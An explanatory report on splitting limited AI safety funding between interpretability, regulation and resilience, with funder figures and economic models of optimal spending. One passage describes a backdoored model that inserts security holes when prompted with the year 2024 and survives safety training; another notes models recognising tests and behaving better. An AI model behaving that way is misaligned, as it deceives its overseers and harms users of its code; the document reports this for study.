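# How to divide limited AI safety funding between interpretability research, regulation and institutional resilience

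## What does it mean to divide a budget between interpretability, regulation and resilience?

AI safety funding is the money that foundations, governments and AI companies spend to reduce the harm that advanced AI systems could do. Some of it pays for technical research, some for the people who write and enforce rules, and some for preparing hospitals, power grids and other services to cope when something goes wrong. The sums are small compared with what companies spend on building AI, so funding one applicant usually means turning down another.

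A hypothetical foundation has $6 million to give away and three proposals to choose from. A university group wants to set up a laboratory to study the internals of large AI models. A national regulator wants a technical unit that can test models itself instead of relying on developers' claims. A group of hospitals wants an incident-response programme to keep wards running if attackers use AI to break into their computers. All three applicants promise to reduce harm from AI, but in such different ways that comparing the proposals takes some work.

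The laboratory would do interpretability research, which explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Training automatically sets billions of numbers inside a model, and its developers do not know what most of them do. The regulator's unit belongs to regulation, which here means binding public rules on AI developers or users, together with the bodies that enforce them. A company's voluntary promise does not count as regulation.

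Institutional resilience is the ability of public bodies, infrastructure and services to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from AI. Many writers use "societal resilience" for a wider idea that also includes communities and social groups. People disagree about what resilience should achieve. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) distinguishes coping, which preserves a system as it is, from adapting, which can change it into something else. After an attack, a hospital could cope by restoring its old records system or adapt by replacing it, which would probably cost several times as much.

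### From the grant to the harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In its example, a developer builds a general-purpose model and makes it available. A criminal uses the model to write deceptive emails tailored to a company's staff, gets into the company's files through one of them, and sells what he finds to a foreign state, which uses it to copy a weapon. A funder can try to interrupt this sequence at any step.

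Rules on developers act at the top, by changing which models companies build and whom they let use them. Rules on users act in the middle, by deterring misuse with a credible threat of punishment. Either kind has to change what somebody does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says companies may not change on their own because much of the harm falls on third parties, and because a firm that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival. A binding rule can hold all the rivals to the same testing requirements. The technical unit is needed because developers know things about their models that outsiders do not, including what went into the training data and what went wrong in internal tests. Its staff find a problem, the regulator uses its legal power to act on it, and the developer fixes the model or holds it back. If the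 regulator lacks that power, the foundation's money pays for well-informed reports that developers don't have to act on.

The hospital programme assumes that some attacks will get through. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks that apply readily to a hospital, and none of them requires knowing which model the attacker used. Stronger log-in checks help the hospital resist attacks. Splitting the network into sections lets staff isolate the infected part while backup systems keep essential work going. Offline copies of the data let them rebuild without paying a ransom. Reporting the incident afterwards helps other hospitals adapt.

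Interpretability research is harder to place in the chain of events leading to harm, because knowledge about a model prevents nothing until someone uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could tell whether the trigger had fired, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The classifier left the model as dangerous as before, so someone still had to run the classifier, believe its results and keep the model away from real software.

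Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its work by this last step. They count interpretability work as actionable if it informs decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve aims outside interpretability. It is unclear how often that happens. Barez and colleagues, several of whom work in the field, call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

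One could read this as an argument for funding the regulator first. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. If this is right, some of the laboratory's discoveries will go unused until a body like the technical unit exists. The same document also offers a reason to fund the hospitals. It makes societal resilience its own research area, on the grounds that growing numbers of incidents show that prevention falls short.

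### Probability times damage

Comparing the proposals requires a common unit, usually expected loss, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a hospital group faces a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would cost it $500 million. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, even though it would lose nothing in most years and $500 million in a year with an attack.

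A rule that halves the probability of the attack saves $5 million a year. A response programme that halves the damage also saves $5 million. Buying both saves $7.5 million rather than $10 million, because each reduces a loss that the other has already reduced. The laboratory's expected saving depends on more factors. If it has a one-in-five chance of producing a detector that would halve the probability of an attack, and developers would adopt such a detector half the time, the expected saving is a tenth of $5 million, or $500,000 a year.

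That comparison favours the offline copies, but they protect only one hospital group, while the detector would protect every organisation that attackers might target with the same model. If eleven such hospital groups would benefit, the laboratory is the better investment. Much of the argument over interpretability is about how likely the research is to succeed, whether anyone will use the result, and how widely it would apply. Nobody has measured these factors with much confidence, but writing down estimates at least lets a funder and a critic see which one they disagree about.

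### The next million

The return on a programme also changes as it grows. The hospitals would presumably spend their first million on whatever does the most good, and their fourth on something that does less. The invented figures below give the expected loss, in millions of dollars, that each successive million would prevent.

| Proposal | First million | Second million | Third million | Fourth million |
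|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital programme | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Regulator's technical unit | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Model-internals laboratory | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With $6 million to spend, the foundation prevents the most loss, $27 million, by giving $2 million to the hospitals, $3 million to the regulator and $1 million to the laboratory. The hospital programme then has the highest average return, which is the total risk reduction divided by the money spent. It prevents $6 million of loss per million spent, against $4 million for the regulator and $3 million for the laboratory. But it also has the lowest marginal return, which is the risk reduction from the next unit of money. Another million would prevent only $1 million of loss at the hospitals, compared with $2 million at either the regulator or the laboratory. If the foundation went by average returns and gave the hospitals $4 million and the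 others $1 million each, it would prevent $22 million of loss.

The last unit of money should therefore buy the same risk reduction everywhere. In the best split above, the last million in each proposal prevents $3 million of loss. If the last million prevented more in one proposal than in the others, the foundation could move money to that proposal and prevent more harm for the same total. This rule assumes that returns fall steadily, so it would fail for a laboratory that produces nothing below a certain size. An even split of $2 million each does almost as well here, preventing $26 million of loss compared with $27 million for the best split.

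Real proposals do not come with such a table. Barez and colleagues nevertheless ask investors to estimate the marginal safety improvement from interpretability against other uses of the same resources before committing large sums. They also recommend defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not decide the outcome. That is a reason to fund more than one proposal, but it does not provide a figure for any of them.

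Every number in the table also has to be a counterfactual effect, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. If the hospitals' insurer was going to insist on offline backups next year anyway, the foundation is paying for one extra year of backups, however good they are. If an AI company's own team would have found the laboratory's detector six months later, the grant brought the discovery forward by six months. If the finance ministry responds to the foundation's gift by cutting the regulator's budget by the same amount, the grant has mostly saved the ministry money. A funder who counts everything a grantee achieves will especially overrate popular causes, because somebody else would have paid for those.

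### Which harm?

The hospital example is a case of misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. Resilience is effective here because it works against any attacker with any model. Rules on developers become less effective as capable models spread. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, whose learned settings anyone can download, are about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. A criminal who runs his own copy can remove the safeguards and won't install the laboratory's detector.

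Priorities change when the risk is loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, working from evidence up to December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. By July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues were describing behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge for safety testing in practice. One reason is that some models can recognise a test and may behave better during it, which makes their outputs poor evidence. Interpretability research might get round this by examining the model's internals, and that is probably the best argument for funding it. The argument for resilience is weaker here, because emergency plans can contain a small failure but can't reverse human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, the outcomes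 covered by the term existential risk. Expected-loss calculations also become less reliable, because the damage is so large that a small change in a guessed probability outweighs everything else in the budget.

Institutions can erode slowly, without an attacker or a malfunction, as people hand over more decisions to AI systems and lose the ability to make them or to notice when the systems are wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues use "passive loss of control" for a scenario in which such over-reliance undermines human control. For example, a hospital's staff might defer to a triage model for ten years. If the model works as its developer intended, the laboratory has no hidden flaw to find and an incident-response team has no incident to respond to. Rules requiring humans to make certain decisions could help, as could money for keeping staff in practice, but neither is quite what the foundation's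 applicants proposed. A funder who cares most about this risk might reasonably ask for all three proposals to be revised.

### What runs out besides money

AI safety work is limited by the supply of skilled people and compute (the specialised chips and computing time that AI work needs), as well as by money. Barez and colleagues note that training one type of interpretability tool on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of chip-hours, and the largest models have far more parameters. Inside an AI company, compute may be a tighter limit than money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models the choice between taking compute for safety work from customer services or from other research.

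Access to models is a further problem for a university laboratory. Most interpretability methods need a model's internal settings and activity, as Orgad and colleagues observe, and companies often keep these private for their most powerful models. The laboratory may have to study smaller public models and hope that the results carry over. It may also hire from the same small pool of specialists as the regulator. If so, a large grant to one raises the cost of staff for the other, and the foundation should consider what each specialist would achieve in each place as well as what each dollar would. The hospitals mostly recruit elsewhere because they need network engineers and people to run emergency drills.

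The remaining limit is political consent, meaning the willingness of legislators, voters and affected companies to accept a measure. It constrains the regulator most, since a technical unit can't compel anyone until a legislature gives it powers. Major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset may also hesitate to slow their own developers. The laboratory and the hospitals need much less political consent, which makes them easier to fund but not necessarily more valuable.

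All three proposals are incremental strategies, partial steps that people can take under present limits and revise later. A ban on advanced AI, a halt to its development or a comprehensive treaty would need far more agreement and would be harder to adjust once in force. Incremental strategies are appealing because of what Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed in the meantime. A regulator's unit can start with a few tests and drop the useless ones next year. A hospital can run a drill and spend the next instalment on fixing whatever failed. Whether a measure is incremental depends little on its size, so a cheap rule that nobody can repeal is less incremental than an expensive programme reviewed every year. The approach depends on being able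 to learn from a failure and still have time to act on the lesson, which is a fair assumption for phishing emails but a much weaker one for loss of control.

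## Who pays for AI risk reduction, and what does the money go to?

Most publicly reported spending on AI risk reduction comes from private philanthropists. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for over half of what they expect to give in 2026. It is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

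Manifund, an online platform where donors publicly fund AI safety projects, keeps a running list of the main funders. The figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and many are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
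| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Four smaller funds | 7 | 33 | 6 |

The 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 column. A foundation with $6 million to give would be near the bottom of the table, so it would need to consider carefully what the large funders would fund anyway.

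### Why the totals disagree

At least three totals exist for Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants. Coefficient Giving itself reports $351 million for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Its public database lists $324.3 million for the fund that handles most of its AI work, and Manifund gets to $409 million by adding $85 million from a separate fund for global catastrophic risks. There is no reason to expect these totals to match, because the funds don't cover the same set of grants as the $351 million figure.

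The database is also incomplete. As Manifund points out, it has no entry for Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to Resolution. Resolution is a new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The database also lacks a grant of more than $70 million to the laboratory Redwood Research and one of $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. For 2026 it lists about $287 million across the two funds, less than Coefficient Giving committed in August. Older entries also change. The second fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants.

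Estimates for Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, vary even more. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimated about $354 million for 2026 by doubling the $177 million rise in Longview's published running total over the first half of the year. The November edition uses $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. The gap of about $150 million comes from the different estimation methods, and Longview may not have changed its plans.

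Some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes small grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors share a panel of evaluators, received about $2 million from another fund on the list. Even if all the money from Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot and Manifund had already appeared in other rows, the 2026 total would fall by only $104 million, or 6%.

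Adding recipients' announcements to funders' accounts would cause a larger error. The research organisation FAR.AI announced more than $30 million of commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), naming Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its five main supporters. Adding that sum to those funders' totals would count much of the money twice.

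### Promises and payments

Most of these figures are commitments, which can take years to pay out. Redwood's $70 million covers two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will get $68 million from Coefficient Giving over three years. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years, which could mean anywhere from about €7 million to €17 million a year. Funders can also withdraw recommendations. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one three days after announcing it, because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

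The distinction matters most for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026) and made about $41 million in grants that year. Manifund counts none of those grants as AI safety funding.

In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor promised at least $1 billion within a year, spread across life sciences, jobs, community programmes and what the Foundation calls AI resilience. He also restated a $25 billion commitment, with no end date, to curing diseases and AI resilience. By December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on *The New York Times*.

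Much of that money has little to do with reducing risk. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 non-profits that will share $50 million. Zaremba wrote in June, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, that the Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. It had not published the list of grants by 1 November. The $250 million in the table is therefore Manifund's guess for the programme, whose recipients outsiders can't yet check.

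### What governments pay

Governments spend much less on the institutes they set up to test advanced AI models. The British science ministry budgeted £66 million for the UK AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). Inflation will reduce what the flat budget can buy. Over the same period, the ministry plans to raise the yearly budget of ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million.

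DSIT reported in its latest accounts that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. The institute also gives grants through its Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. The backers' individual contributions are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fund is British public money or how much is already counted in a philanthropist's total.

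The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is far smaller. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Epoch AI will receive more than twice that each year from Coefficient Giving alone. By comparison, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the federal government pledged that sum in July 2026 to promote AI in scientific research.

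More money might not solve the centre's problems. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press they feared political interference in the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and funding. In June, a House committee passed a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but the vote does not provide any money.

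A full count of public spending would also include the European Union's AI Office. It enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so it fits the definition of regulation better than either testing institute.

### What companies disclose

The largest gap in these accounts is what AI companies spend on safety. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the Foundation's resilience programme, writes that companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, but he gives no sum. The spending that outsiders can see is mostly gifts. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British research on the safety and security of AI agents computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, offered $5 million for safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in 2023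 and now appears to be winding it down.

Even if companies published their internal safety spending, the figures would be hard to interpret. Training a model to reliably follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the engineers' salaries and computing time as either safety or product spending. Nvidia's gift is also hard to measure, because Nvidia itself valued the computing time at $250 million and may spend much less to provide it. A useful disclosure would separate spending on staff from spending on computing and list the activities counted as safety work.

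### Sorting the money into the three strategies

No published account appears to divide this spending between interpretability research, regulation and institutional resilience. The closest is Trace, a database of about $3.5 billion in grants going back to 2007. Manifund (2026), which runs Trace, warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels, that some may be wrong, and that totals for funders who do not report their donations are guesses. The table below sorts only some of the larger named items. Its figures can't be added up because they mix annual budgets with multi-year grants.

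| Use | Items | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research alone | Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for proposals | Not published |
| Public testing that could support regulation | UK AI Security Institute and CAISSI | About $90 million a year |
| Institutional resilience, at least in part | Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants | More than $150 million in 2026, by September |
| Other technical safety research | Resolution, Redwood Research, Tsimerman's institute | More than $240 million |
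| Several uses at once | OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme | More than $130 million |
| Several uses at once | Nvidia's computing time | $250 million over five years |

The largest AI safety grants named in this section went to technical research outside the three strategies, or at least not confined to any of them. Redwood Research, for example, is known for work on AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. A funder choosing between interpretability, regulation and resilience is therefore also choosing not to support the work that received the biggest funder's largest grants.

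Interpretability appears to receive little funding in this table partly because of how funders label grants. FAR.AI has published interpretability research, but it also works on robustness, runs conferences and is starting a division for technical governance. A grant to the whole organisation can't be divided between these activities without its internal budget. Another example is AI Forge, a programme of two American government research agencies, which offers universities about $1.5 million per award for work on interpretability, control, robustness or assurance. The table also omits interpretability teams inside AI companies.

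Only governments can enforce regulation, so philanthropic money for it mostly pays people to design rules or argue for them. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and provides much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, wants to support measures including liability laws, speed limits for AI and off-switches. Coefficient Giving has a policy team in Washington, but its description of the $351 million does not mention policy, so its grants for regulation may come on top of that sum. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, and its managers gave friction over policy-related grants as one reason.

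The word "resilience" can also mislead. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Its model safety work includes alignment research, which would not help a hospital withstand an attack, so it would be wrong to count the entire $130 million as institutional resilience. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants fit better, though some of that money goes to biological risks unrelated to AI. A British scheme described in SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* funded research on misuse, human oversight and strengthening society from a single £5 million pot.

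### Where money is not the limit

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. By Manifund's estimates, Coefficient Giving's 75 AI safety staff, including a share of its administrators, will each account for more than $13 million of grants in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people working on AI resilience and describes the team as "still small".

Coefficient Giving has responded by hiring, shortening its investigations and making larger grants. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its main investigator. Tsimerman's $10 million came through 12 days after the first conversation. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. A grantmaker who has to give away $13 million a year will presumably favour organisations that can use large sums, and shorter investigations leave less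 time to discover that a proposal is weak.

Recipients are also short of people. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and in September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which looks for founders of new AI safety organisations and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It particularly hopes to attract people who now work at leading AI companies. It also expects more donors to arrive and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. This is an argument for spending early, but it depends on how much total spending is worthwhile.

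Other funders have had more money to give than they expected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million but recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons first expected to give $15 million to $25 million and now expects to give about $45 million.

*We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a new platform for small grants, says the platform is needed because big funders take months and cannot handle grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The platform's first round drew 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them and 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round, though some may have found support elsewhere. BlueDot had made 1,181 small grants by November, averaging about $3,000.

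A small early grant can matter a great deal. In 2023, four people used Manifund to give $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million grant. *Regranting in 2026* cites this example in an appeal for donations, so it is presumably one of the platform's best results rather than a typical one.

### A few donors behind many funds

Several AI safety funders rely on the same donors. Moskovitz is one of the two main donors to Coefficient Giving, provides $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million round, and has pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Tallinn provides the other $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and has also pledged to Lightcone Commons. If either man lost interest or money, several funds would shrink at once. New funders have done little to reduce this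 risk. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

The OpenAI Foundation makes funding less dependent on Moskovitz, but it has a conflict of interest. Its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, which could lose value under a strict rule on AI developers. A group campaigning for such a rule therefore has reason to want another donor, though the conflict does not make the foundation's grants to hospitals or biologists suspect. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial stake in the policies it funds.

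### Compared with investment in AI

OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to a report cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The $1.85 billion that philanthropists expected to commit that year would cover about 15 days of that cash burn. OpenAI also raised $122 billion from investors in March and about $15 billion in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The philanthropic total is about 1.4% of those two rounds combined, and OpenAI is one of several companies building advanced AI.

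Cash burn is what a company spends beyond what it takes in, so OpenAI's total spending was higher. But some of that total pays for OpenAI's own safety work, which the philanthropic total leaves out. If OpenAI spent the equivalent of 5% of its cash burn on safety, about $2.25 billion, it would outspend all the philanthropists in Manifund's table combined, and the public accounts would not show it.

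## How much is worth spending in total, and how soon?

AI companies spend far more than the people trying to make AI safe, but the amount worth spending on safety depends on how far extra money would reduce the risk, not on the size of that gap. The $1.85 billion that philanthropists expected to commit in 2026 may already be too much if another billion would barely change the risk, but several hundred billion a year may be too little if another billion would cut the risk noticeably.

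In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a standard model of how people trade income against safety. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States, facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) through reduced economic activity. Many experts think a catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least that likely, so a similar sacrifice might be justified.

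His answer depends on the value American government agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. They estimate it from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head.

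### Consumption against safety

Jones imagines a typical person who divides an income between consumption and mitigation, meaning anything that reduces the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity either goes extinct or survives, and the danger is then over. The person chooses the amount of mitigation, x, that maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here c is the income left for consumption, u(c) is the satisfaction it brings, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x. V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. More mitigation means less to consume now and a better chance of being alive later. The person should keep adding to it until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. If s is the share of income spent on mitigation, that rule becomes

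s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth roughly 180 years of consumption.

Jones finds it plausible that 1% more spending would reduce the probability of extinction by at least 0.01% of its current level, which makes the elasticity 0.01. With a 1% risk, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones, so 1.8% would be about $560 billion a year. Jones called this amount "likely optimal" in a January 2025 draft, then softened this to "could be optimal" in the March version.

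The 1% risk is low compared with AI researchers' estimates. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed the paper at an economics meeting, was less sure that such surveys are reliable. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* quotes critics who think the survey's questions assume too much about extinction, and lists ways people misjudge small probabilities.

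### From 1.8% to 15.8%

The full model replaces the guessed elasticity with a curve relating spending to risk. With no mitigation the risk is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that half, a second year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk that remained, and so on. On these assumptions the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

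| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Risk without mitigation is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Risk without mitigation is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
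| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

More effective spending does not always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk, the best amount to spend is 7.2% of GDP. That amount rises to 15.8% if a year's GDP would eliminate 50% of the risk, but drops to 12.5% at 80%, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the reduction.

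Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from ranges he chose. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he raised the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs where optimal spending was zero fell to 12.8%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a separate model that also supports very large spending. In some cases, the typical person in that model would rather not develop the most powerful AI at all.

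These detailed figures come from the March 2025 working paper, which Jones later published as a chapter of the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The chapter's abstract still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered, but it refers to catastrophic risks over the next "decade or two", while the working paper covered only the next decade. The abstract omits the 15.8%, 8.1% and 33.1% figures. Gilson's interview, from January 2026, still gives the average as slightly more than 8% and the share of zeros as about a third.

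### How well would the money work?

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of AI safety spending lowers the risk of extinction, and the results depend heavily on what Jones assumes about it. He shows that the best amount to spend is zero whenever

effectiveness × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, which is 0.5 in the baseline, and the spending lasts ten years. Willingness to pay is how much people would give to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of income. After discounting, the rest of a life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing half of a 1% risk of losing it is worth 0.6 of a year. The product of the three numbers is 3, well above the threshold of 1 for spending anything. If mitigation were a fifth as effective, or could remove only a fifth as much of the risk,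 the product would be 0.6 and optimal spending in the model would be zero.

The best budget changes abruptly with how effective the spending is. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk, the best budget is 7.2% of GDP, or about $2.2 trillion a year. If it would eliminate less than about 15%, the best budget is zero. No existing evidence is precise enough to distinguish 15% from 20%.

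The quick calculation is less sensitive. With an elasticity a tenth as large, it gives 0.001 × 1% × 180 = 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year. But the elasticity also depends on how much people are already spending. At the baseline optimum in the full model it is 0.275, more than 27 times the 0.01 in the quick calculation. This difference is the main reason the two results are so far apart.

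For lack of a better estimate, Jones drew effectiveness evenly between 0 and 99%, and a more pessimistic range would have produced more zeros. The 33.1% therefore should not be read as the probability that safety spending is useless.

### What ten years of spending costs

The model also seems to contain an error that makes its budgets too large. Spending 15.8% of consumption for ten years would cost the average American about $88,000. In return, the risk of extinction would fall by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000. This budget can't be the best one available, because it costs more than twice what it is worth and spending nothing would be better.

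The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model counts the benefit of ten years of mitigation spending but only about one year of its cost, because it measures the value of life in single years of consumption. Counting all ten years of cost reduces the product in the zero-spending condition from 3 to 0.3, and the baseline optimum becomes zero. Jones's introduction spreads the cost over the years and arrives at 5–10% of income a year before any allowance for effectiveness. The model's 15.8% is well above that, even though the baseline assumes that half the risk can't be removed at any level of spending.

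The quick calculation needs the same correction. Lashkari sets it out in dollars as 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per person. If that pays for the whole period, the total for the American population is about $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over ten years. With the tenfold lower elasticity, it would be $3.4 billion a year, less than twice what philanthropists expected to commit in 2026.

Current spending may still be worthwhile even if the corrected optimum is zero. On Jones's curve, the thousandth billion dollars does almost as much good as the first, whereas real funders can start with the most promising projects. The curve may be reasonable for deciding whether to spend trillions, but it is little help in judging a budget of $2 billion or $20 billion.

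### Testing a particular programme

A funder can also judge a programme without knowing the whole curve. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate what a list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States, and assess them with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety.

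Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending, even if future generations count for nothing. Some longtermists, who put great weight on how the long-term future goes, argue instead that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't base policy on this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would refuse.

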